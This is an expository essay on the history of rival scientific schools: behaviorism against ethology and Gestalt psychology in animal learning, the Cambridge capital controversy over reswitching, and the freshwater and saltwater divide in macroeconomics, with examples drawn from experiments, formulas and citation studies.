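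Most behaviorists ran white rats through mazes or put them in boxes with levers, and Skinner later used pigeons. They thought the species hardly mattered because the laws of learning were universal, so researchers could discover them by studying any convenient animal doing any convenient task. Domjan (2015) calls this view general-process learning theory in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. The school owed a good deal to Russian physiologists, especially Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at a signal that came before food.

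Ethologists wanted to know how behavior evolved. Konrad Lorenz watched ducks, geese and jackdaws around his family home near Vienna. Niko Tinbergen studied gulls and small fish called sticklebacks, first at Leiden and from 1949 at Oxford. *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* (Verplanck, 1955) describes how a male stickleback with a finished nest repeatedly zigzags toward a female and back until she follows him.

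As Kohn explains in a 2024 article on one of their critics, the ethologists hoped to compare such patterns between species as anatomists compare bones. This works only if the similarities come from shared ancestry and not from similar experiences, so the ethologists looked for behavior that did not depend on learning. Lorenz took the strictest view, which almost nobody else shared at the time. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* reports his belief that experience never modifies an instinct and that flexible behavior does not evolve from instinctive behavior.

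The ethologists drew some of their inspiration from Americans. Charles Whitman had compared the behavior of pigeon species. In the 1920s, Leonard Carmichael drugged salamander embryos so that they could not move while they developed. When the drug wore off, they seemed to swim as well as salamanders that had been moving all along.

Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka began Gestalt psychology in Frankfurt around 1910, and Berlin later became its center. They mostly studied human perception, and their main claim was that people perceive organized wholes that can't be explained by adding up separate sensations. If two nearby lights flash one after the other at the right interval, an observer sees one light moving. A tune played in a new key sounds like the same tune, even if every note is different. The Gestalt psychologists thought problem solving was similar, in that a person or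 an animal could suddenly grasp how the parts of a situation fit together. Köhler called this insight.

### Cats in boxes and chimpanzees on Tenerife

In 1927 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell joked that laboratory animals displayed the national character of whoever was watching them. Animals studied by Americans, he wrote, rushed about with "hustle and pep" until they succeeded by chance, while those studied by Germans sat still and thought until they had the answer.

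Edward Thorndike never called himself a behaviorist, but American behaviorists built on his work. He shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside and a door that opened if the cat pushed the right handle or pulled the right loop. A cat scrambled about until it did this by accident. Over many trials it made fewer useless movements, and in the end almost none. From this he drew his law of effect, that an animal is more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it. Watson later reported that 19 hungry rats took over 17 minutes on average to get through a maze the first time, a little over 7 minutes the second time and about 30 seconds by the thirtieth.

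Köhler complained that these tasks gave animals no chance to use intelligence, since nobody can reason their way through a maze they cannot see. He had gone to a research station on Tenerife in 1913, and the First World War kept him there with a group of chimpanzees. He gave them problems whose parts were all in view. When he hung a banana out of reach and left boxes nearby, some of the chimpanzees stacked the boxes and climbed up. A chimpanzee named Sultan had two bamboo sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside his cage. He eventually pushed one into the end of the other and used them to pull in the banana, then collected several more before eating any.

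Russell's serious explanation was that the problems researchers choose to set depend on their philosophy, and animals respond differently to different problems. The two sets of results were therefore compatible, but he warned against trusting any one investigator to survey the whole field. Choices in the analysis can also affect what researchers find. Watson's averages would have fallen smoothly even if each rat had improved all at once, as long as the rats improved on different days.

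Köhler's results were less clear than they looked. Sultan seems to have fitted the sticks together more or less by accident, and only then seen what he could do with them. In 1945 the American psychologist Herbert Birch found that young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks mostly failed to rake in food with one. After three days of playing with sticks, they did it easily. Insight apparently needs experience, a point neither side had emphasized.

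In the 1940s Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats in a box that opened when the cat touched a pole. The cats kept rubbing against the pole in much the same way, which fitted Guthrie's theory that animals repeat whatever movement they made just before they succeeded. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard found that cats rubbed against a pole without any reward, as long as they could see a person. Cats greet people this way, and Guthrie and Horton had been sitting in plain view. Their cats would have behaved much the same whether or not the theory was true, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and hundreds of escapes provided almost no evidence for the theory.

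### Experiments that limited behaviorism

Edward Tolman considered himself a behaviorist but had also spent time with Koffka in Germany. At Berkeley, he and Charles Honzik changed the usual maze experiment by withholding food from some of the rats. They ran three groups through the maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that the third group did as well on day 12 as the group that had always found food.

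The rats must have learned the layout earlier without showing it. Ormrod (2008) points out that this casts doubt on the law of effect and on the early behaviorists' habit of equating learning with changes in behavior. Getting out of the maze may itself have been a small reward, which could explain why the unfed rats improved slightly, but it does not easily explain such a sudden improvement. Researchers who fed every rat from the first day could not have noticed the difference between learning a route and having a reason to use it.

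Keller and Marian Breland had studied under Skinner and ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for advertisements and shows. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the failures. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank for food. The pigs were eager at first, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. A pig eventually took about 10 minutes to carry four coins about 6 feet, and did not earn enough food to live on. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon that was supposed to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead, as raccoons do with crayfish.

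These habits delayed the food, so by the law of effect they should have faded. The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift" because the animals' learned behavior shifted toward their species' natural ways of getting food. They blamed the failed prediction on three assumptions that behaviorists rarely stated: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that an animal can learn to connect any response with any stimulus about equally well.

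The Brelands picked their examples from among many failures and ran no control groups. But their report is more convincing because they made their living from conditioning and had reason to want it to work. In an interview that Cattle Dog Publishing reprinted, Marian Breland recalled that biologists and many psychologists welcomed the paper, while behaviorists, including Skinner at first, thought the couple were deserting them.

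John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the third assumption in 1966. Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then got an electric shock, and others became ill from radiation or a lithium injection. Garcia and Koelling later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the taste, and the sick rats did the opposite.

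This crossover makes the experiment strong because two simpler explanations cannot account for it. If tastes were simply easier to learn about, both groups should have avoided the taste more than the other signal. If illness were simply a worse punishment, the sick rats should have avoided both signals more than the other group did.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that some referees complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets and got the same result. But Domjan, who admired the work, thinks the critics had a point about the missing control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of any light or noise, even if they hadn't learned to connect the two.

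Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off within hours. In 1981 they gave rats just one pairing of a light or a taste with shock or illness. The next day they gave each rat the punishment it had missed, so that every rat had experienced both. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it and the taste if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to link the light with illness or the taste with shock. After 15 years, this ruled out the alternative and showed that Garcia had been right.

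### Lehrman's attack on instinct

The ethologists had an unexamined assumption of their own, so evidence against behaviorism did not necessarily support their view. Lorenz's usual test for an instinct was to raise an animal in isolation and see whether the behavior still appeared. In 1953 Daniel Lehrman, a young psychologist in New York, argued that isolation removes only some experiences. A chick that has never seen another chick peck has still spent three weeks in an egg, where its heartbeat moves its head up and down. That movement might contribute to pecking, and raising the chick in isolation can't show whether it does.

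*Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* makes clear that Lehrman accepted that inexperienced animals behave in fixed ways typical of their species. He objected to calling such behavior innate because the word did not explain how the behavior developed and discouraged people from finding out. The criticism was American but not behaviorist. Lehrman's teacher, T. C. Schneirla, studied army ants in Panama and rejected the idea that one set of laws could cover learning in every species.

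Politics also affected the dispute. Kohn describes how Lorenz, in papers he published under the Nazis, used the supposedly innate behavior of waterfowl to argue against interbreeding between human races. This gave his critics good reason to distrust his use of the concept of innateness, though it did not by itself make his observations of birds wrong.

Leading figures from both sides met at a 1954 conference in Paris, described in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (2024). Tinbergen became friends with Lehrman and gradually changed his mind. In 1961 he wrote to Lorenz that ethologists had been too quick to assume behavior was innate, and had begun systematically studying how it develops only because of American criticism.

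In 1963 Tinbergen called the term "innate" "heuristically harmful" and proposed that a full account of any behavior must explain what triggers and controls it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. He took three of these four questions from the British biologist Julian Huxley and added the one about development, which was Lehrman's question. The scheme also made some of the old quarrel unnecessary, because showing that natural selection shaped a bird's song does not settle whether the bird has to hear other birds to learn it.

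Lorenz refused to drop the word "innate". In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), he argued that Tinbergen and others had dropped only the word and still accepted that behavior becomes adapted in two entirely separate ways, through evolution and through individual experience.

### Whether behaviorism dominated American psychology

Textbooks often say that behaviorism dominated American psychology from the 1920s to the 1950s. Braat and colleagues tested this with 119,278 articles published between 1920 and 1970 in psychology journals, almost all of them American. For each decade, they took the 200 or so most-cited authors and grouped those who were often cited in the same articles.

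The groups that contained the behaviorists never included more than about 28% of these authors. That figure overstates the behaviorists' share, because the groups also included some of their critics. The largest group in every decade consisted mainly of people who measured intelligence and personality, and Sigmund Freud was the most-cited author from the 1930s on. Skinner was not among the five most-cited authors even in his own group in the 1950s and 1960s. Behaviorism's share of citations was still about 27% in the 1960s, contrary to the usual story that it collapsed after the war.

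Citations measure only one kind of influence. Words typical of behaviorist research, such as "reinforcement", became more common in article titles until at least the 1950s. The figures also cover all of psychology, including work in clinics and schools, so behaviorists could have dominated the study of learning while most psychologists worked on other things. Still, the study is a reason to be careful with national labels, because most leading behaviorists were American but most leading American psychologists were apparently not behaviorists.

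### What survived of behaviorism and ethology

From the late 1950s, cognitive psychologists studied memory, attention and language as information processing. They brought back the mental processes that Watson had wanted to exclude, but kept his insistence on publicly observable evidence, inferring what went on in the mind from measurements such as reaction times. The work of the Brelands and Garcia refuted the behaviorist claim that animals learn every connection equally easily.

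The theory of learning itself did better. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, at Hull's old university, proposed that animals learn from errors in their predictions:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is how strongly all the signals present together predict an outcome, and λ is the strongest prediction the outcome can support. ΔV is the change in the prediction from one signal after one trial. α depends on how noticeable that signal is, and β depends on the outcome. If αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1, the prediction from a single signal grows by 0.3 on the first trial, 0.21 on the second and 0.147 on the third, which gives the gradual curve that earlier behaviorists had found.

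The formula also explains a result that repetition alone cannot. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone always comes before a shock, so V is 1 and λ − V is 0. If the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat should learn nothing about the light, however often it precedes the shock. Leon Kamin had found almost exactly this in the 1960s.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains. The cells fired when a monkey got unexpected juice. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. This is close to what would happen if the cells' firing represented λ − V, although the match required a version of the theory that also accounts for time. Watson would probably have disliked describing this as prediction, but the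 research descends directly from his school's experiments.

Garcia's result still doesn't fit the 1972 formula. α must be larger for taste than for light to explain why sick rats learn more about the taste, but smaller for taste than for light to explain why shocked rats learn more about the light. Both can't be true, so the formula needs a separate learning rate for each combination of signal and outcome, and only the animal's biology can determine those rates.

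Skinner's methods also had practical uses. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Skinner (1990) listed behavior therapy, programmed instruction and the care of severely disabled people among them. He was judging his own work, but therapists still use techniques based on conditioning.

The ethologists were right that species differ in what they do and learn, and that evolution helps explain why. Researchers outside the school now take this for granted. Many ethologists gave up Lorenz's strict division between innate and learned behavior after Lehrman attacked it, but Kohn notes that the idea of innateness has since returned in linguistics, neuroscience and other fields. How useful the distinction is remains unresolved.

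### The Gestalt psychologists in exile

Koffka had already moved to Smith College in Massachusetts in 1927. Wertheimer, who was Jewish, left Germany in 1933 and joined the New School for Social Research in New York. Köhler was not Jewish, but he publicly protested against the dismissal of Jewish professors that year. In 1935 he left Berlin for Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania.

The move saved the leaders but broke up the school. They lost their shared institute in Berlin, and Koffka at Smith and Köhler at Swarthmore trained few successors because both colleges mainly taught undergraduates. Koffka died in 1941 and Wertheimer in 1943. Their younger colleague Kurt Lewin attracted many American students, but he taught them social psychology.

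The Gestalt psychologists were already known when they arrived. In the 1920s, the group of authors that included them had more citations in Braat and colleagues' data than the behaviorist group, 3,149 against 2,280. In the 1930s it still had more authors but slightly fewer citations. These figures overstate the Gestalt school's importance because the group also included rivals such as Edward Titchener, who tried to break experience down into simple sensations.

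The evidence supported the Gestalt psychologists' account of perception better than their account of the brain. Psychologists of every kind adopted their findings about how people group shapes and separate objects from a background. Köhler thought electric fields spreading across the brain produced the wholes that people see. In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues laid strips of gold foil on the visual areas of a monkey's brain, which should have disrupted any such fields, but the monkey could still recognize shapes. Köhler disputed the test, but by then little of the Gestalt school remained to defend him.

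## The Cambridge capital controversy

Unlike the exiled Gestalt psychologists, the economists around Joan Robinson at the University of Cambridge kept their posts. Their school still shrank, even though their leading opponent conceded in print in 1966 that they were right on an important point of theory.

Robinson's allies included Piero Sraffa, Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti. Their main opponents, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s the two groups argued about whether economists can add up a country's machines, buildings and materials into a single quantity, "capital", whose scarcity sets the rate of profit.

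The place names fit the two sides only roughly. Frank Hahn, a prominent defender of the American position, taught at the English Cambridge (Cohen and Harcourt, *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, 2003). The two groups also knew each other well. Samuelson befriended Robinson and Sraffa on a visit in 1948, and the two departments later exchanged students (Backhouse, *MIT and the Other Cambridge*, 2014).

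Robinson's group therefore received plenty of outside criticism, though the two sides often misunderstood each other. Solow told a friend in 1953 that he could not understand a word of Robinson's first paper on the subject. After the friend explained it, Solow complained that she was attacking doctrines nobody taught in America. They went on to exchange more than a hundred letters with each other and their colleagues. In one, Robinson told Samuelson that he and Solow were a case of "None so deaf as he who will not hear."

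### In what units to measure capital

Economists often describe a whole economy with a production function, Q = f(K, L), which gives output Q from quantities of capital K and labor L. Robinson complained in 1953 that teachers hurried students past the question of what units K is in.

The question is easy to answer if the economy makes only corn, which people can either eat or plant. K is then measured in tons of seed. An extra ton of seed yields some extra corn, and competition makes the rate of interest equal to that extra yield. In this simple theory, interest and profit are the same thing. The more seed each worker already has, the less another ton adds, so interest falls as capital becomes more plentiful.

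Real capital consists of tractors, looms and oil refineries, which have no common physical unit, so economists add up their values. But those values depend on the interest rate. A machine that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 if interest is 5% and $1,000 if it is 10%. An economist who needs the interest rate to measure capital cannot use that measure to explain the interest rate. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had pointed out the problem with using values decades earlier.

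The argument was heated partly because it concerned whether profits are fair. The American economist John Bates Clark had written in 1891 that "what a social class gets is, under natural law, what it contributes" to output. Robinson's side thought profits depended on who owned the capital and how much the owners invested.

Kaldor's formula for the rate of profit assumes that workers spend all their wages and capitalists save a fraction s of their profits P. Investment I must equal saving, so I = sP. Dividing both sides by the value of capital gives g = sr, where g is the growth rate of capital and r is the rate of profit, so r = g/s. If capital grows by 3% a year and capitalists save half their profits, the rate of profit is 6%. The formula does not include the extra output from another machine.

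Pasinetti showed in 1962 that the result can hold even if workers save too. Samuelson and his colleague Franco Modigliani replied that this requires workers to save little enough, and that if they save more, the capitalists' saving no longer matters. They regarded Kaldor's theory and their own as parts of a larger one.

### Samuelson's champagne

Samuelson himself gave the clearest example of the trouble with capital. Cohen and Harcourt present it as two ways to make champagne from free grapes. Technique A uses 7 units of labor two periods before the champagne is ready, to make brandy that then turns into champagne. Technique B uses 2 units of labor three periods before the champagne is ready, to make grape juice, and 6 more units one period before, to shake the wine.

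A producer who pays wages early loses interest on the money, so each unit of labor costs more the longer it has to wait. Let x = 1 + r, where r is the interest rate per period. Measured in wages, A costs 7x² and B costs 2x³ + 6x. The two costs are equal when

2x³ − 7x² + 6x = x(2x − 3)(x − 2) = 0

The solutions that matter are x = 1.5 and x = 2, or interest rates of 50% and 100%.

| Interest per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
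|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

With no interest, A is cheaper because it uses less labor in total. At moderate rates, B is cheaper because most of its labor accrues interest for only one period, while all of A's accrues it for two. At very high rates, A is cheaper again because B's first 2 units of labor accrue compound interest for three periods. Economists call this return to an earlier technique reswitching. The rates are less extreme than they look if a period is long. With ten-year periods, 50% is about 4% a year and 100% is about 7%.

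In the corn economy, lower interest makes waiting cheaper, so it should lead producers to use more capital per worker. Reswitching breaks this rule. Suppose a producer starts one batch of champagne every period, and measure capital as the wages tied up in unfinished batches, with interest, just after payday. At an interest rate of 100%, A ties up 3 periods' wages per worker and B ties up 2.5. When interest falls just below 100%, producers switch from A to B and so use less capital per worker, contrary to the rule. When it falls below 50%, they switch back to A, and capital per worker rises from about 1.9 periods' wages to 2.5, consistent with the rule.

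Redefining "capital-intensive" would not save the rule, because one of the two switches contradicts it whichever technique is ranked as more capital-intensive. The numbers also illustrate Robinson's complaint about units. A producer using technique A has the same workers and unfinished batches at either interest rate, but the capital per worker is worth 3 periods' wages at 100% and 2.5 at 50%.

### Levhari's theorem and its retraction

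Schefold (2023), in *The rarity of reswitching explained*, finds reswitching in an exchange between two economists in 1907, and Robinson described it in the 1950s. Few people saw how much it mattered until Sraffa published a book on prices and production in 1960.

In 1962 Samuelson tried to show that an economy with many kinds of machine could still behave as if it had a single quantity of capital. His model worked only because he assumed that every industry used capital and labor in the same proportions. Relative prices then stay the same whatever the interest rate is, so the many goods can be treated as a single good.

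His student David Levhari went further in 1965, publishing what he claimed was a proof that reswitching could not happen to a whole economy in which every industry depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. If he had been right, examples like the champagne would have been curiosities limited to single products. But Pasinetti produced a counterexample the same year, and in 1966 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed a set of papers, by economists with doctorates from both Cambridges, that showed in various ways that the theorem was wrong. Levhari and Samuelson retracted it in a two-page note, *The Nonswitching Theorem is False* (1966).

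Samuelson closed the set with *A Summing Up* (1966), which contained the champagne example. He accepted that a lower interest rate can go with less capital per unit of output, and that techniques often cannot be ranked consistently by how much capital they use. He reminded anyone nostalgic for the older theory that "scholars are not born to live an easy existence."

These economists settled the matter in about a year, far faster than the Italian geometers dealt with their faulty proofs, because rival groups were checking each other's work and a counterexample needed only arithmetic. A few people still dispute the result. *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Reswitching of Techniques* (Milana, 2019) argues from a new theorem that Samuelson had no logical reason to give in. But anyone can check that the two champagne costs cross twice, and economists on both sides have accepted the result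 for half a century.

### What the two sides made of it

Robinson's colleagues thought the result destroyed the theory that the scarcity of capital explains profit. Sraffa had said at a conference in 1958 that theoretical measures "require absolute precision". By that standard, a contradiction in the definition of capital was a defect in the theory even if it rarely caused trouble. The historian of economics Mark Blaug, who was unsympathetic, compared rejecting the theory on these grounds to giving up cars for airplanes on learning that a car needs five tires instead of four.

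Samuelson and Solow did not think they had lost much. Backhouse shows that they had never believed that a single quantity of capital literally existed. They had studied under Wassily Leontief, who had proved that economists can rigorously combine production functions only under very strict conditions. Solow wrote in 1955 that a consistent measure of capital was possible "only in very special cases". The next year he published a growth model with one kind of capital, which he regarded as a useful simplification for working with national statistics. He used it to estimate how much growth came from extra capital and how much from better technology, and claimed only that his estimates were roughly right.

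Other theorists dropped the single quantity of capital and treated every machine at every date as a separate good with its own price. Bliss, who had studied at Cambridge and visited MIT, worked this out most fully in a 1975 book. This version is consistent, but it gives up the simple rule. Bliss found no support in it for the idea that an input will be cheaper in an economy that has more of it. Cohen and Harcourt therefore call this a retreat. Harcourt took Robinson's side in the dispute, but the description is fair.

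Robinson herself came to think that reswitching was a distraction, and in 1975 she published "The Unimportance of Reswitching". Her main complaint was that economists compared two economies that had each settled at a different interest rate, then talked as if one had turned into the other. She likened this to running still photographs through a projector and calling the result a film. A real economy that accumulates capital starts with the machines it already has, and where it ends up may depend on the route. This objection also applies to the champagne example, which shows which technique is cheaper at each interest rate but not how producers get from one to the other.

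### How rare the exceptions are

If aggregate capital is an approximation, its usefulness depends on how often it fails. Han and Schefold (2005), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, looked for failures using 32 national tables of what each industry buys from every other, drawn from nine rich countries. They compared all 496 possible pairs of tables, assuming that each of 33 industries could use the method recorded in either table. For each pair, they raised the rate of profit in small steps and recorded each change in the cheapest combination of methods.

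They found 4,389 changes, of which just over 96% were the kind the standard theory predicts. In 60 cases, about 1.4%, a higher rate of profit led to more capital per worker. They found one case of reswitching, in a comparison of Germany and Canada in 1990. The Canadian way of making rubber and plastic products was cheaper up to a profit rate of about 65%, the German way was cheaper from there to just under 70%, and the Canadian way was cheaper again above that.

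The tables had no usable data on machines and buildings that last for years, so the study counted only materials that industries used up. This is a serious gap in a test of capital theory, and it made the possible rates of profit implausibly high. Still, Schefold belongs to the tradition that Sraffa founded and had expected reswitching to be common, so he had no reason to make it look rare. He reports that a later study of 30 countries by another economist also yields a rate below 2%. In 2023 he proved, under certain assumptions about how prices respond to the rate of profit, that the chance of reswitching approaches zero as the number of industries grows. (Another critic of the standard theory, Fabio Petri, disputes the assumption that all possible techniques are equally likely.)

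Han and Schefold thought both sides would claim the result. Economists who want a working tool can accept 96%, but critics can reply, as Han and Schefold do, that physicists have abandoned theories over smaller deviations. Critics can also point out that the value of capital changed with the rate of profit in every case the two examined, even where the rule held.

Schefold has since moved to a different objection. With the mathematician Götz Kersting, he estimated that very few techniques are ever the cheapest. By their formula, if there were a million possible techniques, only about nine would ever be the cheapest. Only one or two would be the cheapest over the realistic range of profit rates, and they would use almost the same capital per worker. Firms would then hardly change their methods when wages or interest changed, and scarcity could do little to set the rate of profit. This may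 prove a better criticism than reswitching, but it is new. The evidence is largely against the original worry that capital per worker would often move in the wrong direction.

The evidence for aggregate capital is also weaker than it looks. Felipe and McCombie, in *The Aggregate Production Function*, report that economists now ignore the old criticisms because production functions fit the statistics well. But in 1971 Franklin Fisher found that the most popular formula fits well whenever wages take a steady share of national income, even if the economy has no true aggregate production function. A good fit is therefore likely whether or not such a function exists, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The simple model also predicts lower profits in countries with more capital per worker. Robinson noted in 1975 that American workers had the most equipment, yet nobody had suggested that American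 profits were unusually low.

### Why the winners lost ground

The English school was right that capital has no general measure independent of the rate of profit, as its opponents accepted. Its broader claim, that class and ownership explain profits better than scarcity does, remains unresolved.

Robinson and Sraffa won the argument about measuring capital, but their school still shrank. When theories of economic growth came back into fashion in the 1980s, the economists who developed them used aggregate production functions as if the controversy had never happened. Someone who counted professors in 1990 would have wrongly concluded that Robinson and Sraffa had lost, so the size of a school decades later is a poor guide to whether it was right.

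One reason is that the critics in Cambridge, England, had little to put in place of the aggregate production function. Kaldor built a growth model that was meant to avoid using one, but to solve it he had to simplify one of his equations. Solow pointed out that the simplified version was mathematically equivalent to a standard production function. Sraffa's approach kept every industry separate, which needed more data and computing power than most economists had. Cohen and Harcourt admit that their side also did little empirical work on investment.

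After 1973, economists turned to the question of why productivity growth had fallen so sharply while prices and unemployment rose. They could measure the fall with Solow's model but not with the theory of reswitching. Robinson and Sraffa both died in 1983. By then Hahn held a chair at Cambridge, and he and Solow were working together against new theories from Chicago and Minnesota.

Cohen and Harcourt add that ideology influenced which conclusions people drew. This seems likely, given what Clark had said about wages and profits, but it is hard to test. People who disliked capitalism had a reason to think that one logical flaw was fatal, and those who approved of it had a reason to dismiss the flaw as small.

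Economists have recently revived the school's technical point without its politics. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) judge that the English side won the battle but "arguably lost the war", because "you need a model to beat a model". They think cheap computing and detailed data have removed the old excuse for lumping all capital together. They model individual industries, with as many kinds of capital and labor as necessary, and derive how the whole economy behaves. They reproduce Samuelson's example and prove that, outside special cases, economists cannot combine different kinds of capital into one quantity, or different kinds of labor. Robinson's generation had been happy to count labor in hours.

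They also give an example in which the simplification changes the answer to a practical question. In the usual model with a single production function, technology that makes capital more productive always raises wages, but in a model with many separate tasks it can lower them. If machines improve at a task that employs many people, and can easily replace them, the displaced workers move to tasks that make less use of labor, where an extra worker adds less output. The average wage can then fall even as total output rises.

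## Freshwater and saltwater macroeconomics

The theories from Chicago and Minnesota that Hahn and Solow opposed were already known as freshwater economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Hall had divided macroeconomists, who study whole economies, into a freshwater group, mostly at inland universities, and a saltwater group, mostly near the coasts.

The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Hall's definitions. Freshwater economists thought recessions and booms come mostly from changes in supply, meaning how much an economy can produce, and that governments can do almost nothing about them. Saltwater economists blamed changes in demand, meaning how much people want to spend. They thought governments could influence demand, at least through monetary policy, which works through interest rates and the money supply.

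Hall called this a gross oversimplification and graded individual economists by how salty they were. He rated Thomas Sargent at Minnesota as distilled water and Robert Lucas at Chicago as Lake Michigan. He assigned both Martin Feldstein at Harvard and Franco Modigliani at MIT to the Charles River, which runs past both universities, but put Feldstein above the dam and Modigliani below it. So even the original joke distinguished between economists in the same city.

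### Prices and expectations

In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, Krugman (2009) explains the saltwater view with the example of a baby-sitting co-op. About 150 couples looked after one another's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour. Members wanted to hold more coupons in reserve than the co-op had issued, so many offered to baby-sit and few went out. That left little baby-sitting to do, which made people even more reluctant to spend their coupons. The co-op was in a recession because members were spending too little, although they could baby-sit as well as before.

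A freshwater economist would reply that prices should have solved the problem. If coupons are scarce, each one should buy more baby-sitting, say 40 minutes instead of 30. The same coupons would then pay for a third more baby-sitting, and people would no longer need to hoard them. Saltwater economists think prices and wages are often sticky, meaning they change slowly. If a coupon still buys only half an hour, the recession continues until someone issues more coupons.

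The two sides also argued about rational expectations, the assumption that people use the information they have well enough not to keep making the same mistake. Lucas combined this with flexible prices. A firm that sees the price of its product rise cannot tell at once whether its customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. A simple version of his theory is

y = b(p − pᵉ)

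Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, p is inflation, pᵉ is the inflation people expected and b is a positive number. If b is 0.5 and prices rise by 4% when people expected 2%, output is 1% above normal. If they expected 4%, output is at its normal level. A central bank that always responds to recessions by creating money becomes predictable, so in this theory its policy stops working.

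Events in the 1970s favored the critics of John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who had argued in 1936 that governments should fight slumps by creating money and, if necessary, spending heavily. Milton Friedman at Chicago had predicted that trying to hold unemployment too low would lead to both inflation and unemployment. Krugman, a saltwater economist then at Princeton, agrees that this happened and that it greatly helped the anti-Keynesian side.

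Saltwater economists found a way to accept rational expectations and still believe that policy could work. Sensible workers and employers may sign contracts that fix wages in dollars for a year or more. Even a policy that everyone expects can then change output, because wages cannot adjust until the contracts end. Economists who built on this idea became known as New Keynesians.

Some freshwater economists moved further from the saltwater view in the 1980s, when Edward Prescott at Minnesota and Finn Kydland at Carnegie Mellon developed real business cycle theory. The theory holds that recessions come from slower technological progress and that workers respond by choosing to work less until conditions improve. Krugman criticizes it for implying that the Great Depression was a "Great Vacation".

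By the mid-2000s many economists thought they had combined the two approaches. Their shared model contained people and firms that plan ahead with rational expectations, as freshwater economists wanted, but also sticky prices and a useful role for the central bank. Economists who disagreed about policy could now argue about particular numbers in the same model. Krugman calls the years from 1985 to 2007 a false peace. Both sides were content to let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fight recessions, because saltwater economists thought this helped and freshwater economists thought it did no harm.

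### What citations and opinion polls show

In *Is Economics a House Divided?*, Önder and Terviö looked for the division in articles from 102 economics journals between 1990 and 2010. They weighted each article's citations to add up to one, so that articles with long reference lists did not count for more. They then tried all 92,378 ways of splitting the top 20 departments into two equal groups and chose the split that best separated departments that rarely cited each other.

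Two departments in the same group averaged 13.67 units of citation, against 11.76 for two departments in different groups, a difference of about 16%. Picking the best of so many possible divisions would produce some gap even in random data, so Önder and Terviö shuffled the citation patterns thousands of times and repeated the search. In 95% of the shuffled versions, the gap was 8.5% or less. The real division is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far from a complete split.

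Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley were in the saltwater group and Chicago, Minnesota and Rochester were in the freshwater group, as the nicknames suggest. But Pennsylvania, NYU and UCLA, all near a coast, were also in the freshwater group, and Michigan, surrounded by the Great Lakes, was in the saltwater group. Terviö had earlier found the same division in data on which departments hire one another's PhDs, so hiring probably explains more of the pattern than location does.

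In the leading macroeconomics journals, the citation gap was twice as large, at 32.6%. It was larger still in econometrics, the study of statistical methods for economics, but there Harvard and MIT were on opposite sides. Ideology is unlikely to explain a split over statistics, so a citation gap does not prove that economists disagree. They may just work on different problems or cite their old teachers.

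The gap also shrank, falling among the top 16 departments from 18.9% in the 1990s to 13.7% in the decade to 2010. Önder and Terviö quote a 2006 essay in which Gregory Mankiw of Harvard said the old quarrel had faded "retirement by retirement", but their evidence suggests it had faded only partly.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found no such division in opinions. They studied a regular poll by the University of Chicago's business school, in which 41 prominent economists from seven leading departments answered 80 questions about economic policy. Only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, though about a quarter were "uncertain". Two economists from the same department, or with PhDs from the same one, were no more likely to agree than any other pair. Gordon and Dahl also looked for camps of any kind, but found only three or four people with unusual opinions.

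The amount of research on a question did predict agreement. The share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large literature than on questions with none. Training did affect confidence. After adjustment for other differences, people with Chicago PhDs rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than people with Berkeley PhDs. People with MIT PhDs were close behind those with Chicago PhDs.

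Both results can be right because they measure different things. Citations reflect which papers people find useful, whereas the poll asked for opinions on policy. Most of the 80 questions had little to do with recessions, and most of the panel were not macroeconomists. The panel also left out most of the freshwater school. Chicago was the only one of the panel's seven departments that belonged to the freshwater group in the citation study, and neither Lucas nor his Chicago colleague John Cochrane was on the panel. The panel had about six people from each department, so Gordon and Dahl could have missed a modest effect.

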